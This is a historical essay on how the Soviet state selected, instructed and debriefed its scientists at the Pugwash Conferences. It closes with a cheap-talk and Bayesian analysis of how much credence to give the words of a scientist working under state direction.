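# Soviet State Use of the Pugwash Conferences and the Credibility of Dialogue with an Adversary's Scientists

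## What Pugwash was and what its critics charged

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are international meetings at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. They began in July 1957 and are named after Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, that hosted the first one. Through the Cold War they gave American, British and Soviet scientists a place to talk about disarmament outside government channels, and in 1995 the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Critics in the West persistently charged that the Soviet scientists took orders from their state and that the meetings served Soviet propaganda. Historians have since been able to check much of this in Soviet archives, and their findings are relevant to anyone who meets with a rival state's scientists, whether to discuss nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence.

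Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial policy talks between private citizens or experts from different states. Official talks between governments are Track I.

### The Manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the exclusion zone. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned about the new weapon on BBC radio that December, then began collecting signatures from eminent people for a public statement. Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died in April 1955. Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955.

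The Manifesto had eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates. It warned that any future world war would be nuclear and would threaten the survival of mankind, and it urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. It also called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and appraise the danger. Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right, but no Soviet scientist signed. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the only signatory from a communist country was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, and that one of the Western laureates, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a declared party member.

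Joseph Rotblat, who chaired that press conference, is the central figure in this history and one of its main witnesses. He was a Polish-born British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. After the Bikini test, he analysed the fallout and worked out that the bomb had three stages, the last of which made it extremely dirty. The American authorities were trying to conceal this. He was the first secretary-general of Pugwash, from 1959 to 1973, and shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with the organization.

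Two years after the Manifesto, 22 scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash. About 70 percent were physicists. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, the international control of nuclear weapons, and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat says the organizers had not planned a second meeting because they thought the first would probably break up in disagreement. It ended in broad agreement, and the participants decided to carry on.

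A Continuing Committee of five carried on the work: Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. It first met in London in December 1957 and grew to nine in 1958, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Pugwash had no constitution and no formal members. A scientist became a "Pugwashite" by attending, and one invitation did not guarantee another. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a collection of studies by historians, find considerable hierarchy behind this informality. The Continuing Committee kept firm control over the choice of locations, programme and guests.

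Pugwash's best-known rule was that people attended as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves," in Rotblat's phrase. The meetings were closed to the press, and participants were not to attribute remarks to their speakers outside the room. These rules were meant to let a physicist try out an idea and drop it without consequence. An official delegate who raised the same idea would have committed his government to something, or at least given the other side grounds to think so.

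The rule did not describe very accurately what happened in the communist countries. The state picked participants for their political reliability, briefed them before a conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Western leaders knew this perfectly well, according to Kraft and Sachse, who regard the claim that scientists could put national allegiance aside as one of the organization's useful myths, which brought people into the discussions and helped to keep them there.

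Western participants were not entirely free either. In his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent Pugwash scholarship, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista points out that American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one government advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. Still, the Americans' situation was very different from that of their Soviet counterparts. An American who disliked his government's nuclear policy could attack it publicly and often did, though this somewhat damaged his reputation in Washington.

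### How the Soviet state governed its scientists

Three Soviet institutions recur in this history. The Central Committee was the leading body of the Communist Party, and its inner circle, then called the Presidium, made the important decisions. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran much of the country's best research. Its governing board, also called a presidium, is referred to here as the Academy Presidium. It issued the written instructions, or directives, that Soviet delegations travelled with. The KGB, the Committee for State Security, was both the secret police at home and an intelligence service abroad.

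In 1955, for example, Russell sent Skobel'tsyn a draft of the Manifesto and invited him to sign. Skobel'tsyn needed the party leadership's approval to reply, and his draft response went to them on 25 June. They accepted his wording, which was friendly but proposed that the signatories first meet and agree on a text. Later that summer, a vice-president of the Academy and a deputy foreign minister put together a delegation for a follow-up conference in London, and the Central Committee's Presidium endorsed the list without objection.

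Aleksandr Topchiev led that delegation and later the Soviet group at Pugwash. He was a chemist, a party member since 1932, a former deputy minister and the Academy's chief scientific secretary. Fabian Lüscher, the contributor to Kraft and Sachse who worked through the Soviet Pugwash group's records, describes him as the link between the party's Presidium and the Academy's. Topchiev reported on his travels to the Central Committee, sometimes to the party leader Nikita Khrushchev in person.

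Suspicious Western officials objected to men like Topchiev because of their ties to the Kremlin. But those ties were also the reason for talking to them, since a Soviet physicist without them could not have passed messages to the leadership. Evangelista has called this the "paradox of state strength": in a centralized dictatorship, an approved scientist can easily reach decision-makers, while a Western scientist can speak freely but may find nobody in government listening.

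### Whether Pugwash began as a front

A front organization presents itself as independent while a party or state secretly controls it. The suspicion had some basis, because organizations close to this description existed and worked in the same field. The World Peace Council, founded in Warsaw in November 1950, campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons and received substantial Soviet funding. Its leading Soviet delegates were given the party's line before every leadership meeting. When Stalin fell out with Yugoslavia, the Council's forerunner condemned the Yugoslav government and broke with the Yugoslav peace committee. The Council's president, Joliot-Curie, signed the Manifesto.

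The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse, provides more evidence for the critics' case than the founders did. Joliot-Curie, a member of the French Communist Party since 1942, was also president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a league of left-leaning scientists' associations founded in London in 1946. The Federation had for years wanted an international conference of scientists on weapons of mass destruction, and its 1953 assembly in Budapest instructed the executive to organize one. A year later its Soviet branch promised to take part and offered Skobel'tsyn for the organizing committee.

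Joliot-Curie proposed a conference to Russell on 31 January 1955. Russell resisted, writing to Einstein that a conference would mean visa trouble and quarrels, and that a very small number of very eminent men could do much more with a statement. The sentence calling on scientists to assemble appeared in the Manifesto's 5 April draft, after Russell had met the physicist Eric Burhop, who was acting for Joliot-Curie. Roberts concludes that the Manifesto called for a conference because Joliot-Curie insisted on it. Burhop later did much of the organizing, and in May 1957 he telegraphed Moscow for the names of the Soviet participants.

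Moscow was also following the drafting. Joliot-Curie complained to the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg, one of the peace movement's main emissaries, that Russell's corrections had introduced pacifist elements into the text. Ehrenburg asked the party leadership for instructions. It replied by asking for more details and for Joliot-Curie's opinion of Russell's intentions.

There was also some concealment. When Burhop was planning an earlier version of the meeting, to be held in India, he assured a colleague that nothing would indicate that the World Federation of Scientific Workers had a role. He attended Pugwash as technical support and kept his name off the closing statement so that the British group would not look too left-wing. Rotblat, writing in 2001, credits Russell with starting the movement and does not mention the Federation. A critic in 1958 who suspected communist involvement in the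 founding was right on that point.

The critic could not have shown that the Soviets controlled Russell or the text. Russell was a firm anti-communist who, in the late 1940s, had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with preventive war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy. He told Joliot-Curie that he wanted to work with him because they disagreed about communism. He also kept control of the text. When Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes in June 1955, Russell suggested that it might be better to issue separate statements. Skobel'tsyn, with the Kremlin's approval, had asked for a drafting meeting, but it never took place. Joliot-Curie's last amendments amounted to a couple of qualifying notes.

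The funding is even better evidence against the charge that Pugwash was a front. In 1956 Rotblat refused £500 from the Federation for the Indian meeting, because he wanted Americans to come and thought the Federation's name would keep them away. Burhop, who was short of funds, complained about the refusal in a letter. The meeting then fell through. Rotblat later blamed the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, but Burhop wrote to his contacts in December 1956 that the reason was mainly financial, and his letter deserves more trust here than Rotblat's recollection 45 years later. If Burhop is right, Rotblat privately turned down communist-linked money when he badly needed it, which would be hard to explain if Pugwash were a front. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, funded the 1957 meeting.

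The Continuing Committee passed a similar test in 1960, according to Rotblat. The Soviet government was planning a world disarmament congress in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Some members were inclined to accept. Rotblat argued that taking part in an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit them in the West, and the committee declined. He says Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat is the only source for the private thanks, and the story flatters him. Still, a Soviet-controlled committee could not have refused such a request, and Soviet members never held a majority.

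Even Joliot-Curie was less obedient to Moscow than his titles suggest. In January 1955 he told the World Peace Council's leaders in Vienna that nuclear war could destroy all human life. This view had just become unwelcome in Moscow, which sent urgent instructions to make him retreat from it in his closing speech. He refused, and according to Ehrenburg he was ready to resign rather than comply.

Roberts's account needs some discounting. He relies in part on an unpublished memoir by Burhop, who later became president of the Federation and had reason to exaggerate its role. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had also been planning a conference of their own, and according to Rotblat, the 1957 meeting used their agenda. But Roberts also draws on letters from the time and reports from Russian archives, and his main finding looks solid. Communists helped to start Pugwash, some of them discreetly, but the anti-communists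 and independents who worked with them kept control of what it produced, so it was not a front by the definition above.

### Three charges that need different evidence

The accusation that Pugwash served Soviet interests still persisted. Evangelista and colleagues note that Pugwash rarely attracted attention in the United States except as a target of red-baiting. The best-known example is a 1961 Senate staff analysis. Soviet hawks, in turn, accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. The Western accusation had some plausibility because the Soviet government was building up its nuclear arsenal as fast as it could while urging everyone else to disarm, and Pugwash also wanted disarmament.

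Much of the argument since then has repeated itself because "front" covers three different claims: that the Soviet state directed its participants, that it used the meetings for propaganda, and that it deceived the Westerners who attended. Any of these can be true while the others are false, but proof of one is regularly presented as proof of all three.

A directed participant is someone who attends as an individual while a state controls his selection, his positions or his reports. Evidence of direction has to come from the Soviet files on who approved a delegation, what its instructions were and what it reported on its return. The historians in Kraft and Sachse leave little doubt that the state controlled selection and reporting. How far it controlled what the scientists said is an open question. Rotblat maintains that the Academy sent its best people, among them the physicists Lev Artsimovich,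 Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, and that they spoke their minds even when it didn't suit official policy. Lüscher writes that the scientists had dual loyalties, to the party and to colleagues abroad. He also notes that their reports to Moscow tended to stress the points on which Pugwash and the party agreed. They may have done this out of conviction, or equally to get permission for the next trip, and the files will not always show which.

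The Soviet press used Pugwash for propaganda. The party daily *Pravda* gave the first conference a brief notice that did not mention the Soviet participants. A month later it printed a statement by 200 Soviet scientists who praised the meeting and called for a larger one to consider steps towards ending nuclear tests and prohibiting nuclear weapons. Rotblat says that the Soviet government tried to use Pugwash and failed. This is fair for the Moscow congress but too generous as a general verdict, since Lüscher finds that Soviet media presented Pugwash as a worldwide association of scientists whose views were close to the party's programme. The Continuing Committee could turn down an invitation but had no say over *Pravda*, so the state could make propaganda out of a meeting even if every participant spoke freely.

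Whether the Westerners were deceived depends on what they believed at the time and whether they gave anything up because of it. Settling that requires their letters, their minutes and the advice they gave their own governments; a directive in a Moscow archive is not enough. Kraft and Sachse see no naivety among the leaders, who understood whom their Soviet colleagues answered to and valued the connection for what it revealed about the Kremlin. Others may have been less alert. Lüscher suspects that the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who took part in the first conference, somewhat underestimated how many agendas his Soviet peers were pursuing. Even participants who knew their Soviet counterparts had instructions could still have been wrong about what those instructions were. The record is thinnest on this point, because the Continuing Committee's minutes are often little more than lists of agenda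 items and its members preferred to settle delicate matters orally.

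## Finding out whom the other side's scientists answer to

The charge that the Soviet state directed its scientists is easier to check than the charges of propaganda and deception, because directing people abroad takes paperwork, and much of it survives in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Lüscher's chapter *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) examines the records from 1957 to 1960.

Anyone organizing a meeting in 1958 lacked these files and had to judge from invitations, speeches and letters. These revealed some, but not all, of what the archives later confirmed, and a few things that looked like state direction had ordinary explanations.

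### Who chose the delegates

Russell invited the physicist Peter Kapitza and the biologist Nikolai Nuzhdin to the first conference in 1957. The historian Doubravka Olšáková writes in *Czechoslovak Ambitions and Soviet Politics in Eastern Europe* (2020), a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, that Moscow kept both men at home and sent Topchiev, Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin instead. The Central Committee's Presidium approved these three and the fourth Soviet participant, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who attended officially as a translator and Topchiev's aide, not as a scientist.

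The same people kept appearing in Soviet delegations. Topchiev and Kuzin, who had been on the delegation to London in 1955, went to the second conference at Lac Beauport, Quebec, in the spring of 1958, along with Skobel'tsyn, Pavlichenko and one newcomer, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov.

An organizer could reasonably have found this suggestive, but it didn't prove much. Skobel'tsyn missed the 1955 London meeting because a United Nations scientific committee he sat on was holding its last session on the same days. Soviet scientists weren't the only regular attendees either, since Rabinowitch missed only one of the 22 Pugwash conferences held in his lifetime.

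Kapitza's case is more telling in hindsight. He joined the Soviet delegation in 1960, when the conference met in Moscow. If a scientist can attend at home but not abroad, the obstacle is probably his government rather than his schedule. But that pattern took more than three years to appear, and an organizer who knew only about the 1957 refusal could not have told which of the two had kept him away.

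### The directives for three conferences

Topchiev's group set out for Lac Beauport with twelve pages of instructions. The party decided the policy and the Academy Presidium issued the instructions. The delegates' main task was to mobilize scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to testing. According to Lüscher, the drafters had considered almost every turn the discussion might take. The delegates were to open with a prepared account of the world situation and then present proposals as their own.

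Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had gone into orbit the previous October, and the drafters wanted to use it. The delegates were to say that mankind had entered a new era and now faced a choice between peaceful coexistence and thermonuclear war. They hardly needed to add that a rocket that could launch a satellite could in theory carry a bomb to any point on earth, because the Americans in the room knew this. But the Soviet Union's ability to strike the United States remained hypothetical for years, according to the historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Lüscher quotes.

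The instructions also covered scientific questions. The delegates were to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone, arguing that fallout from tests could cause cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage but that nuclear fuel and installations for peaceful use posed no danger to health. Soviet research on low doses had barely begun in 1958, and scientists elsewhere disagreed about the genetic effects. The Academy Presidium was therefore telling a biophysicist like Kuzin what to conclude about an open question in his own field. This example shows that a directed participant can be bound on technical matters as well as political ones.

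The Academy Presidium added the Middle East to the Soviet delegates' instructions for the third conference, held at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958. American forces had intervened in Lebanon that July. The delegates were to get the conference to condemn what the drafters called unprovoked operations by the United States and England, which the drafters claimed had brought mankind to the edge of atomic war. They were also to advertise Soviet achievements in science and technology. They seem to have failed to get the condemnation. Lüscher writes in his summary that the scientists agreed that nuclear weapons endangered mankind and used up resources needed for civilian nuclear research, but he mentions no condemnation of anyone.

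By the fourth conference, at Baden near Vienna in the summer of 1959, the three nuclear powers had suspended testing, and their diplomats were deadlocked in Geneva over a permanent treaty. Much of the dispute was about inspection. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors work on its territory. The United States and Britain doubted that the proposed controls would be effective, particularly against explosions underground or at high altitude. If scientists could help with any part of the dispute, it might have been this one, since Pugwash participants had been discussing methods of inspection since the second conference.

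The Soviet delegates, however, arrived with orders to insist that all tests end permanently and as soon as possible, and to refute Western objections about controls, which the drafters of those orders had already called unjustified. Topchiev did not attend. Rotblat, in his early history of the conferences, described the discussions as very heated, with Americans and Soviets blaming each other for the deadlock. This is roughly what one would expect if one side had instructions to treat the other's technical doubts as excuses.

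Soviet participants in all kinds of international scientific conferences got such briefings, so the existence of a directive doesn't show that the party had special plans for Pugwash. Lüscher also cautions that the Lac Beauport directive reveals a lot about the party's aims but little about how freely the delegates could act there. He does find that every directive centered on whatever Soviet diplomats were arguing about at the time, usually the test ban.

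Soviet diplomatic positions were public, so attentive Western participants could compare the Soviet speeches at Baden with what Soviet negotiators were saying in Geneva. If a delegation's arguments change whenever its government's do, its members are probably working from instructions.

A scientist's agreement with his government is weak evidence by itself that he answers to it, because scientists can also influence policy. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had helped bring about the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear testing in March 1958. A Soviet scientist who defended that halt at a conference might have been repeating the party line, or he might have favored a halt before the party did.

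Letters that Soviet scientists wrote between conferences could also be part of an assignment. In August 1957 the Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and decided that the Soviet participants should use their personal contacts with Western colleagues to promote a mass meeting of scientists in Moscow. A friendly letter from a Soviet physicist that autumn may therefore have been written partly to carry out this decision.

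Another example came after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960. Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to condemn the flight, sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee and encouraged them to protest publicly. Lüscher cites no order to send this letter, and Topchiev may have been genuinely indignant. Rabinowitch replied that everyone was very unhappy about the setback to relations, which he attributed to the shooting down of an American "observation plane."

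### How good the evidence on Pavlichenko is

Pavlichenko is the participant who best fits the critics' picture of a Soviet delegation, but the evidence on him is limited. Lüscher states without qualification that Pavlichenko monitored the 1957 meeting for the KGB, and later in the chapter calls him an informant. Lüscher gives page-level archive references for the directives and reports, but for this claim he cites two earlier studies, by Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner, and no file from the KGB or anyone else. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether Pavlichenko was a career intelligence officer using the translator's job as cover or a translator who had to report on what he heard.

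Pavlichenko's later career shows that he was more than an interpreter. He co-wrote three Soviet books about Pugwash, published in 1960, 1964 and 1967. In September 1986 Pugwash's Geneva office (1986) wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that Pavlichenko was back in town for the arms negotiations and had asked about Meselson's trip to Moscow. Pavlichenko had stressed that he and Chervov, presumably the General Staff's arms-control specialist Nikolai Chervov, had arranged the trip through "separate channels." Arranging it that way required good connections in Moscow. These might have been with the KGB, but they could equally well have been with the party, the Foreign Ministry or the military.

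The distinction between an officer and an informant may matter less to an organizer than to a historian. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies prepared, estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens on the United Nations staff were intelligence officers and said that all of them had to help the KGB when asked. This is an adversary's estimate, made a generation later about a different institution, so it is not evidence about Pavlichenko himself. But if a similar rule held for scientific delegations in the 1950s, the KGB could have obtained a report from any Soviet participant, and keeping the translator out would have achieved very little.

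It would also have been hard to justify, because a delegation that brought its own translator was meeting a real need. Rabinowitch, who was born in Russia, often had to interpret for the Soviet scientists because no other American scientist at the conferences spoke Russian. The Western participants could see that Pavlichenko was not a scientist and that he came again in 1958, but they had no way of knowing whom he reported to.

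### Topchiev between the party and his peers

Topchiev is harder to classify, since the man who carried the directives was also the one with whom Western scientists corresponded.

Russell tried early on to find out what Topchiev really thought. When they met in the Welsh village of Chirk on 25 October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, Russell asked him about it. Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account, since he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. The source is Topchiev's own record of the meeting, and he had good reason to write down a safe answer, so he may have said more. If the record is accurate, Russell learned from the evasion that a senior Soviet academician would not offer even a tentative opinion on Hungary before he had seen what *Pravda* was printing.

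Topchiev was a cautious official, but he could get an American idea to Khrushchev within a few months. At Lac Beauport, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev liked the suggestion, and in Moscow he had the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, who ran the nuclear ministry, which had the cover name Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

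In June 1958 they put the proposal to Khrushchev, describing it as a wish of the American scientists and attaching a memorandum that called for relaxing tensions in everything from troop numbers to trade. On 17 June the Central Committee's Presidium replied favourably and told them to prepare the necessary documents. No such meeting took place that year, but the idea returned in 1960 and led to a Soviet-American study group.

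Lüscher takes the episode as a sign that the party elite seriously considered ideas from Pugwash. This may be a little generous, since approving a visit that never happened required nothing of the leadership. But the episode does show that messages travelled up to the leadership as well as down from it. Topchiev went to Quebec with twelve pages of other people's opinions and came back with a proposal that none of his superiors had asked for, and he got the leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme to support it.

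Szilard used the same route again in September 1959, when he wrote to Khrushchev and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper. The paper defended what was then called the balance of terror, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy its cities. Official Soviet policy was complete disarmament, so the paper was awkward for Topchiev to forward.

On 9 October he handed the material to the Central Committee with a covering letter that attacked it. He wrote that Szilard was basically calling for the legalization of nuclear weapons and for a "cynical price list of cities" that the two sides could annihilate. Topchiev recommended against publishing the paper in the Soviet Union. He explained that the editors would have to print a sharp criticism alongside it, which would not help relations with a Pugwash participant.

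This was censorship, but it also offered some protection. Topchiev kept an unwelcome argument away from Soviet readers but made sure that the leadership received it. He spared Szilard a public attack that could have damaged their correspondence, by then more than two years old. The harsh words in the covering letter would also have protected Topchiev himself if anyone had asked why he was passing on such material. Szilard could see none of this. Khrushchev did not answer the letter, and for all Szilard knew, Topchiev had never passed the paper on.

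Topchiev died in December 1962, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over the Soviet group in 1964. According to Lüscher, its members found more ways to set their own agenda under Millionshchikov. The routine of the late 1950s is therefore not a reliable guide to how the group worked in later decades.

### Two accounts of the Moscow conference

In October 1959 Topchiev also asked the Central Committee to let the Academy host a Pugwash conference, which he described as "politically advantageous for us." It opened in Moscow on 27 November 1960. The Soviet delegation was by far the largest yet and included, besides Kapitza, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and Anatolii Aleksandrov, Kurchatov's successor as director of the Institute of Atomic Energy.

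In their official statement, the participants called the discussions cordial and constructive. But in an internal report from December 1960, the Soviet delegation wrote that the Americans had made accusations from the very beginning and that the arguments had followed Cold War lines. It singled out several Americans, among them the biochemist Paul Doty, for repeatedly provoking disputes. The delegation assured Moscow that its own members had kept to the party line and defended their government's policies whenever necessary.

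Confidentiality does not guarantee that the document is honest, but it is probably fairly accurate about obedience in the formal sessions. In *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза* (2025), a study of the conference as Soviet cultural diplomacy, Petrova concludes from official documents and the Soviet press that the delegation's arguments, including those for general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, fully matched the party's guidelines.

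But both accounts were written with their readers in mind. The participants who issued the public statement wanted the conferences to continue and had good reason to leave out the quarrels. The Soviet delegates were writing for officials who could end their participation and who wanted to hear about loyalty and struggle. Lüscher borrows the historian Stephen Kotkin's term "speaking Bolshevik" for the habit of using the party's vocabulary to prove that one belongs. A Soviet physicist who had spent a pleasant evening discussing inspection with an American, and had conceded a point or two, had little to gain by reporting this.

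There are specific reasons to doubt the reports. Paul Rubinson, in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"* (2020), another chapter of the volume, counts Doty among the mainstream participants who had connections in the US government and argued for arms control on technical grounds. In the same year that the delegation complained about him, Doty took over the correspondence with Topchiev from Szilard, who was in poor health. Doty was therefore one of the Americans with whom the Soviet group dealt most directly, even though it had portrayed him as a troublemaker.

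Topchiev's report on the 1958 Kitzbühel conference is also somewhat suspect. He told the Academy that the Soviet view had overcome forceful opposition and prevailed in the Vienna Declaration, the conference's statement of principles. Rubinson traces the declaration to a text Rabinowitch had drafted on the responsibilities of scientists. The Soviet delegates may have won changes to the wording, but Topchiev was claiming a good deal of credit for a document with an American origin.

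The reports are more trustworthy where they include something that reflects badly on the writer. At Kitzbühel, Topchiev read out a telegram of greetings from Khrushchev. He later told the Academy that some Western scientists had taken this as proof that their Soviet colleagues simply repeated the government's position, but that his delegation had persuaded them it showed how much influence scientists had on the government. His delegation may not have persuaded them, but the Western scientists almost certainly did complain, since he had no reason to invent that. Their complaint shows that some participants recognized that the government was directing the Soviet scientists.

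Similarly, the 1960 report described the discussion of Soviet-American relations at the bilateral meeting after the conference as candid, even though it again accused the Americans of political bias. Two of the Soviet scientists worried that the American government and press would hinder further exchanges. They would have worried less about this if they had only been doing their duty.

The reports are therefore best read as accounts in which the writers made themselves look as obedient as they plausibly could. Lüscher thinks it is hard to say how well the party's control worked in practice, because little evidence of the informal conversations survives.

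Officials in Moscow used the information that reached them. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls that from about the beginning of 1964 influential Americans proposed to Soviet officials, and to some well-known scientists who took part in Pugwash, that both countries give up missile defences. Word of these approaches reached Moscow, where Timerbaev's job was to collect them carefully. An American who raised the subject with a Soviet scientist could therefore expect the Soviet government to record his remarks, and may have wanted it to.

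### Czechoslovakia and East Germany

Sometimes a scientist answers to a government other than his own. In July 1960 František Šorm, a biochemist and the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. When the Soviet authorities heard, they went to the Central Committee of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and forced a reversal. Olšáková found in the Academy's records that Moscow then dictated which Czechoslovak scientists should attend. The Western participants would have met a few professors from Prague with no indication that Moscow had picked them.

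At the end of that conference, the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Polish academies agreed to coordinate their national Pugwash committees, which made it easier for Moscow to supervise its allies. East Germany was not one of the original three, but it followed the general pattern Olšáková describes for the region, in which the national Pugwash group was built around the academy of sciences and the Communist Party controlled the academy.

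Still, Moscow's control varied by country and over time. The Czechoslovak group worked closely with the Soviets, but in the 1960s it also developed its own plans, including an unsuccessful one for an international peace institute. It lost this freedom after the Prague Spring of 1968.

Olšáková, citing state police archives, describes Theodor Němec, the secretary of the Czechoslovak committee, as a long-term agent of both the Czechoslovak and the Soviet intelligence services. His reputation abroad evidently did not suffer, since he later became vice-director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Němec and Pavlichenko are too few cases to establish a rule, but neither was there for his science. Pavlichenko translated and Němec ran an office, jobs that gave them a reason to listen to conversations or read correspondence without having to contribute ideas.

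### A working list of signs

The list below omits reporting to one's government because independent participants do it too. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sat on President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee. As soon as he got back from Lac Beauport, he told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger American security. Topchiev also reported to his government when he got home, but unlike Wiesner's, his government had approved his name and supplied his arguments before he left.

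The signs visible at the time all have innocent explanations, so a single one should not count for much, but several in one delegation over several meetings are much harder to explain away. The signs that only the archives revealed are stronger, but they come decades too late for an organizer to use.

| Sign of direction | Example | Visible at the time? | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
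| The state sends someone other than the person invited | Kapitza and Nuzhdin, 1957 | Yes, but not the reason | Illness or a clash of dates, as with Skobel'tsyn in 1955 |
| A scientist attends at home but not abroad | Kapitza, 1957 and 1960 | Only after several years | Health, family or work |
| A non-scientist keeps coming with the delegation | Pavlichenko, 1957 and 1958 | Yes, but not his alleged KGB role | The delegation needs a translator |
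| Arguments follow the government's current diplomatic position | Test-ban controls at Baden, 1959 | Yes, by comparison with official statements | Sincere agreement |
| A delegate asks colleagues to join a public protest against their own government | Topchiev's letter on the U-2, 1960 | Yes | Genuine indignation |
| A delegate will not comment on his own state's recent actions | Topchiev on Hungary, 1956 | Yes, to Russell | Lack of information or ordinary caution |
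| The party leadership approves the names | First conference, 1957 | Suspected; archives confirmed it | A routine exit formality |
| Delegates carry written instructions, including on scientific questions | Lac Beauport, 1958 | Suspected; only archives revealed the text | Routine for all Soviet delegations |
| The internal report contradicts the public statement | Moscow, 1960 | No, archives only | The authors exaggerate their loyalty |
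| Another country picks the delegates | Czechoslovakia, 1960 | No, archives only | Hard to find one |
| An intelligence agent runs the national committee's office | Němec | No, archives only | Hard to find one |

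## Judging what a directed scientist's words are worth

An organizer who has noticed several of these signs in a delegation still has to decide how much of what it says to believe. It would be a mistake to dismiss everything a scientist under instructions says, because he can tell the truth, and sometimes his instructions require it. But his seeming sincere is a poor reason to believe him. A better test is whether he would have said the same thing if it were false. If so, the listener has learned very little from it.

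### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Two friends who want to meet can tell each other where they will be, since neither gains by lying. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that less information gets through as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, and that beyond a certain point none does. The interests of physicists from rival states partly overlap. Both want to avoid a nuclear war, but each would also like the other's government to accept his own government's terms.

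A costly signal is an action that a state would be less willing to take if its claim were false. In his *Introduction* to a book on the subject, Reiter (2025) credits one version of the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state can make a commitment credible by making it impossible or very damaging to break. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this method tying hands and distinguishes it from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands when he makes a commitment that his own public will punish him for abandoning. He sinks costs when he pays up front, for example by mobilizing troops.

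A halt to nuclear testing fits neither description very well, because weapons designers lose a little more each month it lasts. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds a category for this, installment costs, and finds in experiments that such signals can improve credibility when the costs are high. At the start of a halt, the state has given up almost nothing, particularly if it has just finished a series of tests.

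Western commentators made roughly this argument in the autumn of 1958, after monitoring stations detected four new Soviet explosions despite the Soviet Union's unilateral halt that March. Time magazine reported that American experts were certain the Soviets had begun planning the new series before they finished the previous one. It also quoted a journalist who said that students of Soviet diplomacy increasingly doubted that Moscow had ever wanted to stop. If the experts were right, the Soviet Union had given up almost nothing by halting tests in March, so the halt was weak evidence of its intentions.

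A scientist at a conference can rarely show his state's sincerity through action, such as halting nuclear tests, because he doesn't control the test sites. He can only talk, so his listeners have to judge which of his remarks to take seriously.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an American listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Moscow would accept a test ban with some inspection on Soviet territory. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) A Soviet delegate makes a moving plea for a ban. Because his directive tells him to, he would very likely make the plea whether or not Moscow would accept inspection. The probability that he makes it is 0.95 if Moscow would accept inspection and 0.90 if it would not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06.

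To update a belief, the listener multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio. A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.06 gives about 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. However good the speech was, it raised the listener's estimate by only about one percentage point.

Suppose the delegate says over dinner that his country could accept a few foreign inspectors, something his government has not said. The listener thinks a delegate would say this with probability 0.40 if Moscow would accept controls and 0.10 if it would not. The remark is therefore four times as likely if Moscow would accept controls, and it raises the listener's belief that Moscow would from about 30% to about 63%.

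A state can also plant such remarks, perhaps to make the Americans hopeful so that they put off their own tests, or to find out how they react. If planting raises the probability of the remark to 0.30 when Moscow would refuse controls, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the remark raises the listener's belief only to about 36%.

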